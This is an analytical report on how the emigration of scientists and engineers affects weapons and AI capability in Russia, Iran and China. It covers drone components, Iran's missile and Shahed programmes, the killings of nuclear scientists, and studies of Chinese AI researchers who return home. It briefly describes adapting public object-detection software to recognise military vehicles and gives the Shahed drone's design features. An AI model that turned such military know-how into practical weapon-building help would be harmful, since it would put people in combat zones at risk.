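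The V2U recognises objects with YOLOv5, a program that a software company published in 2020 for anyone to download. YOLOv5 runs each video frame through a neural network once and returns a box around each object it finds, with a label and a confidence score. To adapt it to recognise military trucks, for example, a developer collects a few thousand pictures of them, marks the trucks by hand, and continues the training on those pictures. A small team with a few graphics cards can do this in weeks. The team doesn't need the researchers who worked out how to build such a network, because those researchers, most of them abroad, have already published their results.

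Russian developers also build government and military applications on open-weight language models, including the American Llama, the French Mistral and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Emigration makes less difference when developers can download the hardest part of the work for free, but Russia then depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models. Putin said in November 2025 that defence and the security services must use only AI developed in Russia, which would be hard to reconcile with building on foreign models.

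### Where the components come from

Russia also gets engineering by buying parts. CSIS used a Ukrainian military intelligence database of more than 5,350 components from captured Russian weapons and selected the 705 drone components that could support AI.

| Component type | Number | Largest countries of origin |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | United States 57%, Switzerland over 20%, Netherlands 8% |
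| Memory | 122 | United States 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | United States 38%, China 16%, Japan 15% |

American companies made about 56% of the parts and Chinese companies less than 9%, counted by where the manufacturer has its headquarters. Most of the parts reached Russia through intermediaries, mainly in China and Hong Kong, without the makers' involvement. The selection includes every processor that could in theory run AI, so it overstates how many drones use AI.

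The V2U drone's computer is an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a palm-sized module for robots, on a Chinese circuit board. Russia has few engineers who could design such a chip and no factory that could make it, as was already the case before 2022. The module also comes with software tools that save Russian programmers months of work. Stopping deliveries of the module would probably harm Russian drone autonomy more quickly than persuading another thousand programmers to leave.

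Russia has also turned to other people to replace the engineers who left. Iran supplied the design of the Shahed drones that Russia now builds itself. Volunteers set up training centres for drone operators in about 20 cities, and the Defence Ministry copied their methods and absorbed some of their units when it created Rubicon in August 2024. The government also wants universities to produce 15,500 AI specialists a year by 2030, up from 3,048 in 2022. New graduates cannot replace the senior developers who left, at least for several years, but they can label images and retrain public models.

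### Why Russia is not at the frontier of AI

Russia has no model that competes with the best American or Chinese ones, and its national AI strategy does not aim for one, but it still trains its own. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, trains its GigaChat models itself and published the weights of a large one in November 2025. Yandex, Russia's main search company, started its YandexGPT 5 Pro model from the weights of Qwen.

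Scarce computing power is the most important reason for the gap. The strategy aims to raise national capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The 2030 target equals about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, if it uses the high-precision measure common in supercomputer rankings, but only about 1,000 if it uses the lower precision common in AI training. Leading American companies already train models on clusters of more than 100,000 such chips, so even the higher estimate for all of Russia in 2030 is smaller than one of these clusters.

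Sanctions explain much of this scarcity. They stop Russian companies from buying advanced chips openly, and smuggling makes up only a small part of the difference. CSIS cites the shipment from India of servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips, which at around $30,000 each would be 10,000 chips at most. Even without sanctions, Russia would lack the capital to compete. Russian companies invested about $1.5 billion in AI in 2022, and the target for 2030 is about $11 billion a year. Microsoft spent roughly three times that target on data centres and equipment in a single quarter of 2025.

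Russia was already behind in frontier AI, and emigration widened the gap. Frontier AI depends on a few hundred experienced people who can run very large training jobs, so losing even dozens of them matters, and senior developers were more likely to leave. But engineers who know how to train a model on 50,000 chips cannot use that knowledge where nobody has that many. The shortage of computing power is also a reason for them to leave, so the gap cannot be divided neatly among its causes.

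### Yandex and Nebius

The history of Yandex supports this ranking of the causes. Its parent company was Dutch and listed on Nasdaq, which suspended trading in its shares days after the invasion. The European Union sanctioned its founder, Arkady Volozh, in June 2022, and he resigned as chief executive. In August 2023 he publicly condemned the invasion as "barbaric", and the EU lifted the sanctions the following year.

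In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold all its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors and managers for about $5 billion. The price was at least 50% below market value, a discount the Russian government requires when the seller is based in an "unfriendly" country. The businesses sold had brought in more than 95% of the group's revenue. The parent kept four young businesses, a data centre in Finland and about 1,300 employees, many of whom had moved out of Russia. It renamed itself Nebius, after its cloud computing business, and now rents out data centres full of Nvidia chips to AI developers.

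Nvidia and other investors put $700 million into Nebius in December 2024. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy $17.4 billion of computing capacity from the company until 2031. Meta signed a contract for about $3 billion that November, and a second one worth up to $27 billion in March 2026. The Microsoft contract is worth about $3.5 billion a year, more than twice what all Russian companies invested in AI in 2022.

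Unlike most emigrants, the Nebius engineers moved with their managers, a working data centre, a stock market listing and enough cash to buy chips. They had built cloud systems and large computing clusters at Yandex, and abroad they could do the same work with far more hardware and richer customers. This suggests that Russia's AI companies lacked chips and capital more than talent. The comparison is imperfect, because renting out computers is a different skill from training the best models, and Nebius benefited from a worldwide shortage of computing power.

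The direct loss to Russia's armed forces was small because these engineers worked on civilian cloud services. The gain abroad is also mostly civilian, as American AI companies get more computing capacity. Russia lost the option of moving these engineers to military work later, but it still has that option with the people who stayed. Yandex's Russian business kept the search engine, the language models and most of the staff. When Putin created a presidential commission on AI in February 2026, its members included the defence minister, the director of the FSB and a representative of Yandex.

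## Iran: heavy emigration alongside a drone and missile industry

Educated people have been leaving Iran since the 1979 revolution. Over the same decades, the country built the missiles and drones that it fired at Israel in 2025 and 2026, and Russia now makes one of those drones. Iran is therefore a long-running test of whether emigration weakens a weapons industry.

### Purges, crackdowns and wars

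In October 1979 the revolution's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, said of the scholars who had fled, "Let them escape". From 1980 his government closed the universities for about three years to rid them of Western and un-Islamic influence. According to the Migration Policy Institute's *Iran Loses Highly Educated and Skilled Citizens during Long-Running “Brain Drain”*, Iran had 44% fewer professors in 1982 than in 1980, a much larger proportional loss than Germany's dismissals after 1933. But the figure includes professors who retired or lost their posts and stayed in Iran, so it overstates emigration. In 2006 President Ahmadinejad launched another campaign against "liberal and secular" academics.

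More people left after the state crushed protests in 1999, 2009, 2019 and 2022. Asylum counts show some of this increase, though the ones cited here do not identify engineers. In *Migration and Brain Drain from Iran* (Stanford University, 2020), Azadi, Mirramezani and Mesgaran found peaks in claims between 1984 and 1991, from 1999 to 2001, and after 2009. Claims were highest in 2016, at over 70,000. That was seven years after the 2009 protests, and the route through the Balkans to Germany had just been open, which probably explains the peak's size better than repression does. After the 2022 protests, the Stimson Center reported 1,579 Iranian asylum claims in the European Union in February 2023, compared with a monthly average of about 1,100 in 2022.

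Israel and Iran fought a twelve-day war in June 2025. In January 2026 the Iranian state killed thousands of protesters and cut off the internet. Iran was then at war with the United States and Israel from 28 February to 8 April 2026.

### Where the figure of 150,000 a year came from

Many articles say that 150,000 to 180,000 educated Iranians leave every year, usually citing the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The attribution most likely originated with *How Extensive Is the Brain Drain?* (Carrington and Detragiache, 1999), an article in the IMF's magazine. It estimated that around 25% of Iranians with a higher education were living in the OECD's mostly rich member countries in 1990. That is the share living abroad at one point in time, and the article gives no yearly outflow for Iran. It also does not rank Iran first, since the share was 26% for Ghana and over 77% for Jamaica.

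In March 2004, Esfandiari's *Iran*, an article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, attributed a yearly emigration figure of "more than 150,000" to the IMF but named no document. Radio Zamaneh's *Iranian officials deny brain drain affecting country* (2010) cited a 2009 IMF report as the source for a figure of 180,000 a year and for Iran's ranking of first among 91 countries. Ajam Media Collective's *Exploring Iranian Migration* (2015) reports that some critics say this IMF report does not exist. Iran's science minister also used the 150,000 figure, telling the public that 150,000 talented people left each year at a cost of $150 billion (Al-Monitor, 2014).

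That cost works out to $1 million per person and about a third of Iran's annual output. Esfandiari also gave a lower estimate of $50 billion, citing "local sources". Later articles attribute that figure to the World Bank.

Azadi and his colleagues at Stanford subtracted the passengers who flew into Iran from those who flew out and found an average net outflow of about 63,000 people a year since 1979, including children and people without degrees. That is less than half of the claimed 150,000 educated emigrants a year, although some years were far above the average and a net figure hides people who left while others returned. At the claimed rate, educated emigrants alone would have added 1.5 million people in a decade, about half of the 3.1 million Iranian emigrants of all kinds that the Stanford team counted in 2019. The team's total is at the high end of estimates, and figures based mainly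 on United Nations data put it at about 1.9 million.

Other widely quoted figures are also totals misreported as yearly flows. IranWire, a news site run by Iranian journalists abroad, wrote that more than 50,000 students had left each year for seven years. *Iran migration outlook* (Salavati, 2021) puts the number of Iranian students enrolled abroad at any one time at 50,000 to 56,000 for most of those years.

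### The best record of who left

Salavati ran the Iran Migration Observatory, a research centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. The observatory's yearbook used passport-office data to find where Iran's best school pupils were living in August 2020.

| Group | People | Living abroad | Left and returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School Olympiad medallists, 2001–12 | 2,765 | 37.2% | 4.4% |
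| Top 150 in the university entrance exam, 2001–15 | 5,666 | 25.5% | 3.7% |
| Top 1,000 in the university entrance exam, 2001–15 | 53,926 | 15.4% | 2.6% |

Better pupils were more likely to have left the country. The shares who have left will probably rise, because someone who took the exam in 2015 was about 23 in 2020, and many Iranians leave after a first degree. Even so, 42,243 of the entrants who had ranked in the top 1,000 were still in Iran, a large pool for employers to recruit from.

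Newspapers have published higher figures. Arab News' *Brain drain blights Iran economy as youth seek greener pastures* reported that 140 of the 255 pupils (55%) who competed in international Olympiads between 1993 and 2007 were at leading universities abroad. This may not contradict the passport data. Salavati's group averages 230 medallists a year, far more than Iran sends to international contests, so it must include winners of national medals, who are less likely to get offers from foreign universities.

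In April 2020 Sorena Sattari, Iran's vice-president for science, called the brain drain "one of the biggest lies" about the Islamic Republic and promised accurate statistics from the Observatory. The yearbook containing this table appeared the following year, with a foreword by Sattari.

Iranian graduates who study abroad rarely go back. In 1979, 90% of Iranian students in the United States intended to return, but by 2017 fewer than 8% of new Iranian doctorate holders planned to, the lowest share of any nationality. The stay rate for Iranian graduates is 97%, which is consistent with those plans.

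To count Iranian researchers abroad, Azadi and his colleagues collected about 120,000 Persian surnames from papers written in Iran and searched for them on papers from other countries. Many of these surnames are also common among Arabs, Turks or Pakistanis, so the team used a list of a thousand names that almost only Iranians have to estimate how many of the matches were Iranian. For example, if 2% of authors in Iran have a name on the list but only 1% of the matches in Germany do, about half of the German matches are probably Iranian. The team estimated that there were around 110,000 Iranian researchers abroad, equal to a third of Iran's research workforce by headcount, although this includes children of emigrants who were born abroad. Only about 2% had returned.

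Salavati reports that a government scheme to bring people back had attracted 1,989 specialists by April 2021, over 60% of them in engineering fields. Those 1,989 are about 2% of 110,000.

### Plans to leave

Surveys give much larger numbers than border records because they measure intentions. *Escalating emigration and the "drought" in Iran's IT industry* (Bizaer, 2022) quotes the Observatory's finding that 50% of people in Iran's start-ups and 44% of students and graduates were planning to emigrate. *The Creative Solution to the "Brain Drain" from Iran*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, cites the Observatory's 2023 figure that 67% of high-tech staff were "in various stages" of emigrating, which could include people who had only begun to look into it.

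The Observatory distributed its questionnaires online with help from a start-up group and a technology news site, and people who want to leave have more reason to answer a survey about leaving. Some people who plan to leave also cannot get a visa or the money. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how unhappy these workers are than of how many will leave. Bizaer notes that there is no clear data on how many IT experts have left.

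In August 2023 the government cut the Observatory's budget and closed its offices, according to INSS. The passport data therefore end before the 2022 protests and both wars.

### Why they leave

Vahid Garousi, a software engineer who moved to Canada around 2001, gave Esfandiari several reasons for leaving. He could earn about 500,000 tomans a month in Iran, worth $600 then and less than $5 by the end of 2025. He could not play pop music in his car or speak freely, the authorities blocked even educational websites, and US sanctions stopped Iranians from submitting papers to the main international engineering society.

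Economic hopes seem to strongly affect when people leave and return. Salavati observes that fewer people left and more specialists came back after the 2015 nuclear deal, which lifted many sanctions, and that the wish to leave grew again when the United States reimposed them in 2018. The government scheme recorded 538 returns in the Iranian year that began in March 2017 and 272 the following year. Repression did not ease much during the deal, so it cannot explain these changes, though it may explain why so few of those abroad ever return.

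Visa type is weak evidence of why someone left Iran. Salavati found that work and income were the main reasons for leaving, but most Iranians entered Western countries on study, family or humanitarian visas because work visas were hard to get. The asylum seekers and foreign students therefore include engineers who needed a job as well as dissidents.

For programmers, an internet shutdown is both repression and a loss of income. The newspaper Agos reported in 2026 that Iran had spent nearly a third of the year offline. A German company had already moved ten employees and their families from Tehran to Armenia after the 2025 war because its clients would no longer tolerate dropped connections. A trade unionist quoted in DW's *Iran sees hundreds of thousands of jobs lost due to war* (2026) said that thousands of freelancers, programmers and content producers could no longer work. The Iranians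 in Agos's article mentioned the internet more than the bombs, though the article was about people who work online.

### Leaving to avoid military work

The evidence that engineers leave Iran specifically to avoid weapons work consists of a few individual cases. None of the surveys described here listed this as a reason for leaving.

Iranian police arrested Omid Kokabee, a doctoral student in laser physics at the University of Texas, in early 2011 at the end of a visit home. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison for contact with a hostile government. In letters from prison he said the real reason was his refusal of repeated invitations to work on military projects. The authorities released him on parole in 2016, after he had developed kidney cancer. He had gone to America to study, and there is no evidence that he went to escape the invitations. But his case suggests that refusing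 military work could be dangerous even for someone who had already left Iran, if he returned to visit.

Other nuclear specialists left with the help of foreign intelligence services. Shahram Amiri, who worked at a university linked to the defence ministry, disappeared during a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in the United States. He claimed that the CIA had kidnapped him, while American officials said he had come willingly and that the agency had paid for his information. He went home in 2010, and Iran hanged him in 2016. His motives are too unclear for his departure to count as a refusal of weapons work.

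Many young men probably also leave to avoid military service, but this does not mean they object to missiles. Conscripts usually do jobs such as guarding gates or driving lorries rather than developing weapons.

### What keeps engineers in Iran

Military service is one of the main barriers to leaving. Men must serve for up to about two years, and without proof of service or an exemption they cannot get an ordinary passport. A student who has not served can go abroad if he leaves a deposit, which the state keeps if he does not come back.

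Graduates of free state university courses must also work in Iran for a period, usually as long as their course. Until they have done so or paid for their education, the university can keep their degree certificate, which foreign employers and universities normally want to see. Everyone who flies out also pays an exit fee. Rich families can afford these costs, but the fallen currency makes them and the air fare much heavier for an engineer on a local salary. Agos reports that military service, exit fees and travel costs have trapped many professionals.

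Some engineers can do a research project for the armed forces or work at an approved institution instead of serving as ordinary soldiers. This gives the defence ministry cheap access to talented graduates, some of whom stay on. The arrangement resembles Russia's draft deferment for IT workers, but it sends engineers directly to military research. The government also offers emigrants help with their service obligation to encourage them to return. Of the 1,989 specialists who returned under its scheme, 401 received this help, although Salavati does not say how many of them did defence work.

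Western governments have also added barriers. A 2012 US law denies visas to Iranians who want to study for a career in Iran's oil, gas or nuclear industries. US student visa rules also require applicants to show that they intend to go home. A petroleum engineer from Tehran could therefore be refused a visa either for planning to return to Iran's oil industry or for planning to stay abroad.

The European Union sanctioned Sharif University in 2012, citing its links to missile research. Graduates of Sharif and other technical universities often face long security checks or refusals in Europe and Canada. In 2019 the United States listed the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel army, as a terrorist organisation. Conscripts cannot choose where they serve, so an engineer assigned to one of the Guards' offices for two years can later be denied an American visa. In June 2025 the United States suspended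 nearly all new visas for Iranians, including students.

These refusals are meant to keep weapons knowledge out of Iran, and they may do so for a few specialised courses. But they also leave graduates in a country where the Revolutionary Guards are among the biggest employers of engineers. Engineers with a defence institute on their CV have the worst alternatives to staying in their jobs, because that background makes it hard for them to gain admission anywhere else. Sanctions thus help Iran keep its defence engineers, though they are meant to weaken that workforce.

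### How Iran built its missiles and drones

Iran started its missile programme in the 1980s, just after the university purges, because Iraq was firing Scud missiles at its cities. It bought Scuds from Libya and North Korea, and a small team from the Revolutionary Guards learned to use them, took some apart and began copying the parts. The longer-range Shahab-3 was based on a North Korean design. Engineers then replaced imported parts with Iranian ones, improved the guidance, and moved to solid fuel, which makes a missile quicker to launch.

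The team's leader, Hassan Tehrani Moghaddam, died with 16 others when a missile base near Tehran exploded in 2011. Iran went on to produce more accurate missiles than it had under him. By the time he died, the programme had factories, test records and a generation of trained staff, so it could replace its founder.

The Shahed-136 attack drone is relatively simple. It weighs about 200 kilograms, carries a warhead of around 40 to 50 kilograms, and has a propeller driven by a small piston engine copied from a German design. The crew enters the target's coordinates before launch, and the drone flies there using satellite navigation and motion sensors. It cannot search for or recognise a target. In 2022 Ukrainian intelligence counted 52 foreign-made parts in one of these drones, 40 of them from American companies. Most were ordinary electronic components sold worldwide. An engineer who left Iran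 for a chip company in California could easily have helped design one of them without knowing it would end up in an Iranian drone.

Iran publishes no figures for its weapons workforce, but designing such a drone takes dozens or hundreds of people. The state can fill those places from the 42,243 top exam entrants who stayed, and it also recruits capable engineers who ranked well below the top 1,000. It offers them steady pay, research money and a way to meet their service obligation. It also selects for loyalty, so the emigration of dissidents harms the programme less than one might expect from the total number of emigrants. Azadi and his colleagues argue that the government sees the departure of troublesome citizens as good for its stability.

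Copying works less well for more complicated weapons. Iran still flies American fighters that it bought before the revolution, and in June 2025 Israel reported losing no crewed aircraft over the country. Advanced fighters, jet engines and air defences need a broad industry with many experienced specialists, so four decades of emigration might have held back these projects. Sanctions, lack of money and an arms embargo that lasted until 2020 would have held them back anyway, and nobody has separated these effects from those of emigration.

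### The killing of scientists

Killing a scientist removes their expertise more completely than emigration does, because an emigrant can still come home or answer a colleague's questions by email. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed four Iranian scientists and engineers, most of them connected to the nuclear programme, and in November 2020 a remote-controlled gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's work on nuclear weapons. Iran blamed Israel. Five months after Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran began to enrich uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. The killings did not stop enrichment, but they may have slowed warhead design, which is different work.

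In June 2025 Israel killed at least fourteen nuclear scientists within days, several of them at home with their families. They included Fereydoon Abbasi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation who had survived a bomb in 2010. Israel's ambassador to France said the deaths would set the weapons programme back by years. Britain's foreign secretary replied, in effect, that bombs cannot destroy decades of knowledge. Israel also said its first strikes of the 2026 war killed the head and a former head of SPND, the defence ministry body that Western governments link to nuclear weapons research.

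The effect on warhead design is unknown. Iran suspended cooperation with UN nuclear inspectors in July 2025, so outsiders can no longer track even its enriched uranium. The loss could be serious, because only a small group worked on the weapons project before 2003, and they knew which experiments had failed. Younger engineers have the group's reports and some of its training, but have never run the whole project.

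The killings have probably also changed how the state treats the survivors. In August 2025 Iran executed a nuclear scientist, Roozbeh Vadi, for allegedly passing Israel information about a colleague who died in the June attacks. A young physicist now has reason to fear both Israel and his own security service, but it is not known whether fewer graduates are entering the field.

The strikes did not end missile and drone production. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in June 2025, and eight months later it could still launch missiles and large numbers of drones at Israel and the Gulf states. Attacks on factories and materials may have harmed production more than the loss of people did. In late March 2026, a second attack on the Mobarakeh steel company in Isfahan, Iran's largest steel producer, stopped all work there. Cars and fridges need steel as well as missiles and drones,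 so the attack also put civilian workers out of their jobs.

### Artificial intelligence

Emigration probably weakens Iran's AI capability more than its drone industry. AI research depends on the computer scientists and mathematicians foreign universities most want, and they can do nearly the same work in Toronto as in Tehran, with far better equipment. Azalia Mirhoseini and Mohammad Norouzi both earned bachelor's degrees at Sharif University of Technology and doctorates in North America. Mirhoseini went on to co-lead Google's early research on using AI to design chips, and Norouzi co-founded the image-generation company Ideogram.

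Iranian companies struggle to keep the people who remain. One founder told Bizaer that his firm of about 40 employees went bankrupt after key staff emigrated. He said only large companies could afford the $2,000 or $3,000 a month that the best specialists could now ask. Some specialists stay in Iran but work remotely for foreign employers, so the country still loses their labour. An industry association official said the shortage covered programming, software engineering and cyber security. Bizaer connects the shortage to cyberattacks on Iran's railways, fuel stations and steel plants in 2021 and 2022, although capable foreign hackers have also broken into well-staffed networks.

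Patent data suggest that much of Iranians' inventive work happens abroad. Iranians living abroad registered 96% of the patents by Iranian-born inventors between 2007 and 2012, compared with 17% for China, according to data from The Economist cited by the Migration Policy Institute. Sanctions exaggerate the gap by making it harder for inventors in Iran to file patents abroad, but some of it is surely real.

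Iran had 18 university teachers for every 100 graduate students in 2005 and fewer than 8 by 2020, according to Azadi and his colleagues. The main cause was a deliberate expansion of student numbers, but the emigration of young academics also made it harder to hire enough teachers.

Iran could not train a leading AI model even if all its AI researchers came home. US export controls keep it from buying advanced chips openly, and long internet shutdowns cut researchers off from the code and data they normally download every day. Iranian developers, like Russian ones, adapt models that others have published. The Tehran company Part AI, for example, built its Persian-language model Dorna on Meta's Llama 3. Iranian state hackers also use foreign services directly, and Google reported in January 2025 that they used its Gemini chatbot more than any other government-backed group it tracked.

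This has had little effect on the armed forces so far, because a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs almost no AI. Drones that find their own targets when jamming cuts off satellite navigation would need more. Russia has shown that a small team can build simple versions of these drones from public software and a foreign computer module, and Iran has enough engineers left to do the same.

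## China: AI researchers and weapons scientists who stay abroad or return

Few Iranians who graduate abroad go home, so Iran staffs its weapons programmes mostly with people who never left. China has far more engineers at home than Iran does, and many of its scientists have also returned from abroad. Some of those who went back in the 1950s built China's first nuclear missiles.

### The 1989 crackdown and the law that let students stay

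Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing on 3 and 4 June 1989, giving Chinese students in the United States reason to fear going home. In April 1990 President Bush ordered officials to put off deporting them and to let them work until January 1994. Congress offered them permanent residence in the *Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992*.

Chinese nationals qualified if they had been in the United States at some point between 5 June 1989 and 11 April 1990, had lived there since, and had spent no more than 90 days in China between April 1990 and October 1992. The president could have cancelled the offer by certifying that it was safe to return, but did not. Applicants did not have to prove that they had protested or that the Chinese police wanted them, so the number of green cards does not measure how many recipients were political refugees.

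Lan's *Effects of Green Cards on the Wages and Innovations of New PhDs* cites a total of more than 80,000 beneficiaries, most of whom were illegal immigrants and not students, so the total is not a count of scientists either. The website Immigration History puts the total at about 50,000.

Lan studied the smaller group who earned American doctorates in science and engineering. The share of new Chinese doctorate holders with only a temporary visa fell from over 90% before the law to about 25% by 1994. Four to eight years after graduating, those who benefited earned 9% more, wrote fewer papers and produced more patents than a comparison group. A green card let them take jobs at companies, government agencies and high-security laboratories that did not hire people on temporary visas. The law mainly changed what work Chinese scientists did in America, and did not change the share who intended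 to stay.

Fear of the regime after 1989 was probably not the main reason so many Chinese scientists stayed in the United States. More than 90% of the Chinese who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still there five years later, according to *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. Most of them had arrived too late for the Chinese Student Protection Act of 1992 to cover them.

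### Why students stay or go home now

In early 2024 the research firm Multicultural Insights surveyed 1,252 Chinese graduate students in the United States, 80% of them working towards a doctorate. Himelfarb, Esipova and colleagues (2024), in *Study of Chinese Graduate Students in the United States*, report that 43% planned to stay, 40% planned to return and 17% were undecided. Students could give up to three main reasons:

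| Reason to stay (533 students) | Share | Reason to return (497 students) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic prospects in the US | 34% | Family | 41% |
| Career prospects in the US | 27% | Economic prospects in China | 23% |
| Political stability in the US | 22% | Social network in China | 21% |
| China's limits on where people may register as residents | 15% | Discrimination in the US | 21% |
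| Social network in the US | 7% | Political stability in China | 16% |

Careers and family clearly explain more of these plans than politics does. But the survey cannot show how many students plan to stay abroad for political reasons, because citing "political stability" is not the same as opposing the government, and none of the listed reasons mentions repression or censorship. About half the students said that wanting to "get out of China" had influenced their decision to study in America, but they could have meant getting away from politics, exam pressure or their parents. Students with relatives in China may also have answered cautiously, particularly because a Beijing think tank helped plan the survey.

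The firm found most of its respondents by collecting names and addresses from university websites, and added others through social media. It stated a margin of error of 3 points, which assumes a random sample, but its sample was not random. The firm also mistakenly reported that a majority of the students agreed that American democracy is "a true democracy", when only 22% did.

Researchers have found clearer political motives among other emigrants. *A little bit freer* describes middle-class Chinese people who moved to Hungary for a safer, more relaxed life in which they could speak more freely. Chau and Gherghina (2024) interviewed 25 wealthy Chinese people who had left after Xi Jinping took power in 2012, and describe economic opportunity as one of several intertwined reasons for leaving. Neither study is about engineers, and 25 interviews cannot show how common a motive is.

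### AI researchers in America and at DeepSeek

Two studies of Chinese AI researchers seem to disagree about whether they go home.

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, started with a sample of 675 people who had papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, the leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. By late 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

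The other study, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), examined researchers at DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose R1 model set off a fall in technology shares in January 2025. It looked up everyone credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalogue that lists the institutions researchers have given on their publications. An update, which the Hoover Institution published in June 2026, covers 356 authors of seven papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had never listed one outside China. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

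| | Carnegie | Hoover |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People at US institutions in 2019 | Authors of DeepSeek papers, 2024–26 |
| Size | 100 | 356, of whom 271 had known affiliations |
| Result | 87 still in the US, 10 in China | 145 only ever in China; 70.3% of the mobile ended up there |
| Who is missing | People who never went to the US, or left before 2019 | Everyone who did not work on a DeepSeek paper |

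Both results can be true because the first sample is of people in the United States and the second is of people who built a Chinese model. In an invented example, 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 of them return to China. A Chinese laboratory hires 40 of those 100 and 60 people who never left. A survey of the original 1,000 would show that 90% had stayed in the United States or gone somewhere other than China. A survey of the laboratory would show that every employee who had been to the United States had come back. The second result would be the same whether 50 or 500 of the 1,000 had gone home.

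The Hoover figure of 70.3% is therefore not a return rate. Zegart and Johnston conclude that America has a retention problem because its institutions train researchers who leave, but their data cannot show the size of that problem, since a Chinese engineer who stayed at Google had almost no chance of entering the sample. The Carnegie result is better evidence on retention, although it covers only 100 people, so from sampling error alone the true share who moved to China could be about 5% to 18%. It also describes people who had already chosen to be in America in 2019, not students making that choice now.

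The Hoover figures also contain errors. The 2025 study lists some DeepSeek authors as currently working at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. It also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although he studied in Hangzhou and built his career in China. OpenAlex has probably merged some authors with other people of the same name, as Scopus sometimes does. Such mistakes make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are, so the true share who never left China may be above 53.5%. The figure could also be too high, because someone who took a master's degree abroad without publishing there would seem never to have left. The update uses a stricter rule for including authors, which may have removed some mistakes.

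The most important finding about DeepSeek is probably that China can train enough people at home to build a model near the frontier. Carnegie's figures are consistent with this. The share of sampled NeurIPS authors who worked at Chinese institutions rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. More Chinese researchers were choosing to stay in China from the start, so the United States could keep nearly all its current Chinese researchers and still see its share fall.

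The ten returnees in the Carnegie sample also achieved more than their number suggests. Two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI in 2023. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best open-weight models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models, so some of the expertise Yang took to China now benefits American companies.

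### How many scientists go back

The Stanford Center's brief covers a much larger group than either AI study. It summarises work by Shihang Ru and colleagues (2026), who tracked over 1.2 million authors in highly selective journals of chemistry, physics and the life sciences between 2003 and 2022. They counted a scientist with a Chinese name as a returnee when the address on that scientist's papers changed from a foreign institution to one in China. There were 31 returnees in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. They counted nearly 10,000 over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States.

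The 45-fold rise overstates how much more willing scientists have become to go home. Far more Chinese scientists were working abroad in 2022 than in 2004, so more could return. Many more people in China were also publishing in these journals, and the share of papers with at least one author in China rose from about 4% to 27%. The average returning scientist did become stronger, but nearly all of that change was in chemistry. Returning chemists later outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed in America, while returning life scientists fell behind theirs.

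Returnees also seem to help the scientists around them. When a Chinese scientist who already had foreign co-authors first wrote a paper with a returnee, the quality of the scientist's work, measured by citations, rose by about 8% that year and about 15% three years later. This fits Waldinger's finding that German scientists' work suffered when they lost a close co-author. Ru and colleagues also found that one more returnee at a typical institution was associated with a 17% gain for local scientists who had never worked with a returnee, but Waldinger found no such effect among German colleagues who did not write together.

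China's laboratories may have had more to learn from a newcomer than Göttingen did. The 17% figure is also weaker evidence than the co-author result, because universities that were improving quickly probably attracted returnees more easily. The team accounted for how strong each institution already was, but this does not fully solve the problem.

China's official statistics suggest that most students who go abroad return, whereas American data show that about 83% of recent Chinese doctorate holders stay in the United States. Kwan reports in *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* that 703,500 students left China in 2019 and 580,300 came back, which the government counts as a return rate of 82.5%.

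Both figures can be right, because most students who leave China do not take a doctorate. In 2024 only 6,116 Chinese students earned American doctorates in science, including the social sciences. The Chinese figure also divides the number of people who returned in one year by the number who left that year. This is not a true return rate, because most of those who returned had left in earlier years. In 2020, when the pandemic kept students at home, more people returned than left, so the rate would have been over 100%. Returns then dipped and recovered, reaching 495,000 in 2024, according to Chinascope's *Nearly 495,000 Overseas Students Returned to China in 2024*.

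CSET's *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question* argues that China also gains from scientists who stay abroad, because they are more productive there and can support Chinese research from a distance. *Creating and Connecting US and China Science* estimates that China-born researchers working in America contributed to 27% of papers with a US address in 2018, and that returnees contributed to 38% of papers with a Chinese address.

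### The push from the United States

In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Prosecutors soon concentrated on academics who had not disclosed foreign funding or posts. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese descent, according to Kwan, and many of the cases collapsed. The department ended the programme in February 2022.

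*Reverse Brain Drain?*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarises the main study of the China Initiative's effects, by Yu Xie and colleagues (2023). They used publication records to find scientists with Chinese surnames who had started their careers in the United States and later gave an address abroad. The number who left rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and departures increased by 75% after the Initiative began. The share going to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% in 2010 to 67% in 2021. The number going there therefore rose about fourfold, from about 430 to 1,750, while departures to other countries less than doubled.

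The Initiative probably caused some of this increase, but the study cannot show how much. Departures were already rising before 2018, China was spending more on science every year, and the pandemic began during the period. The Initiative also affected every comparable group of scientists.

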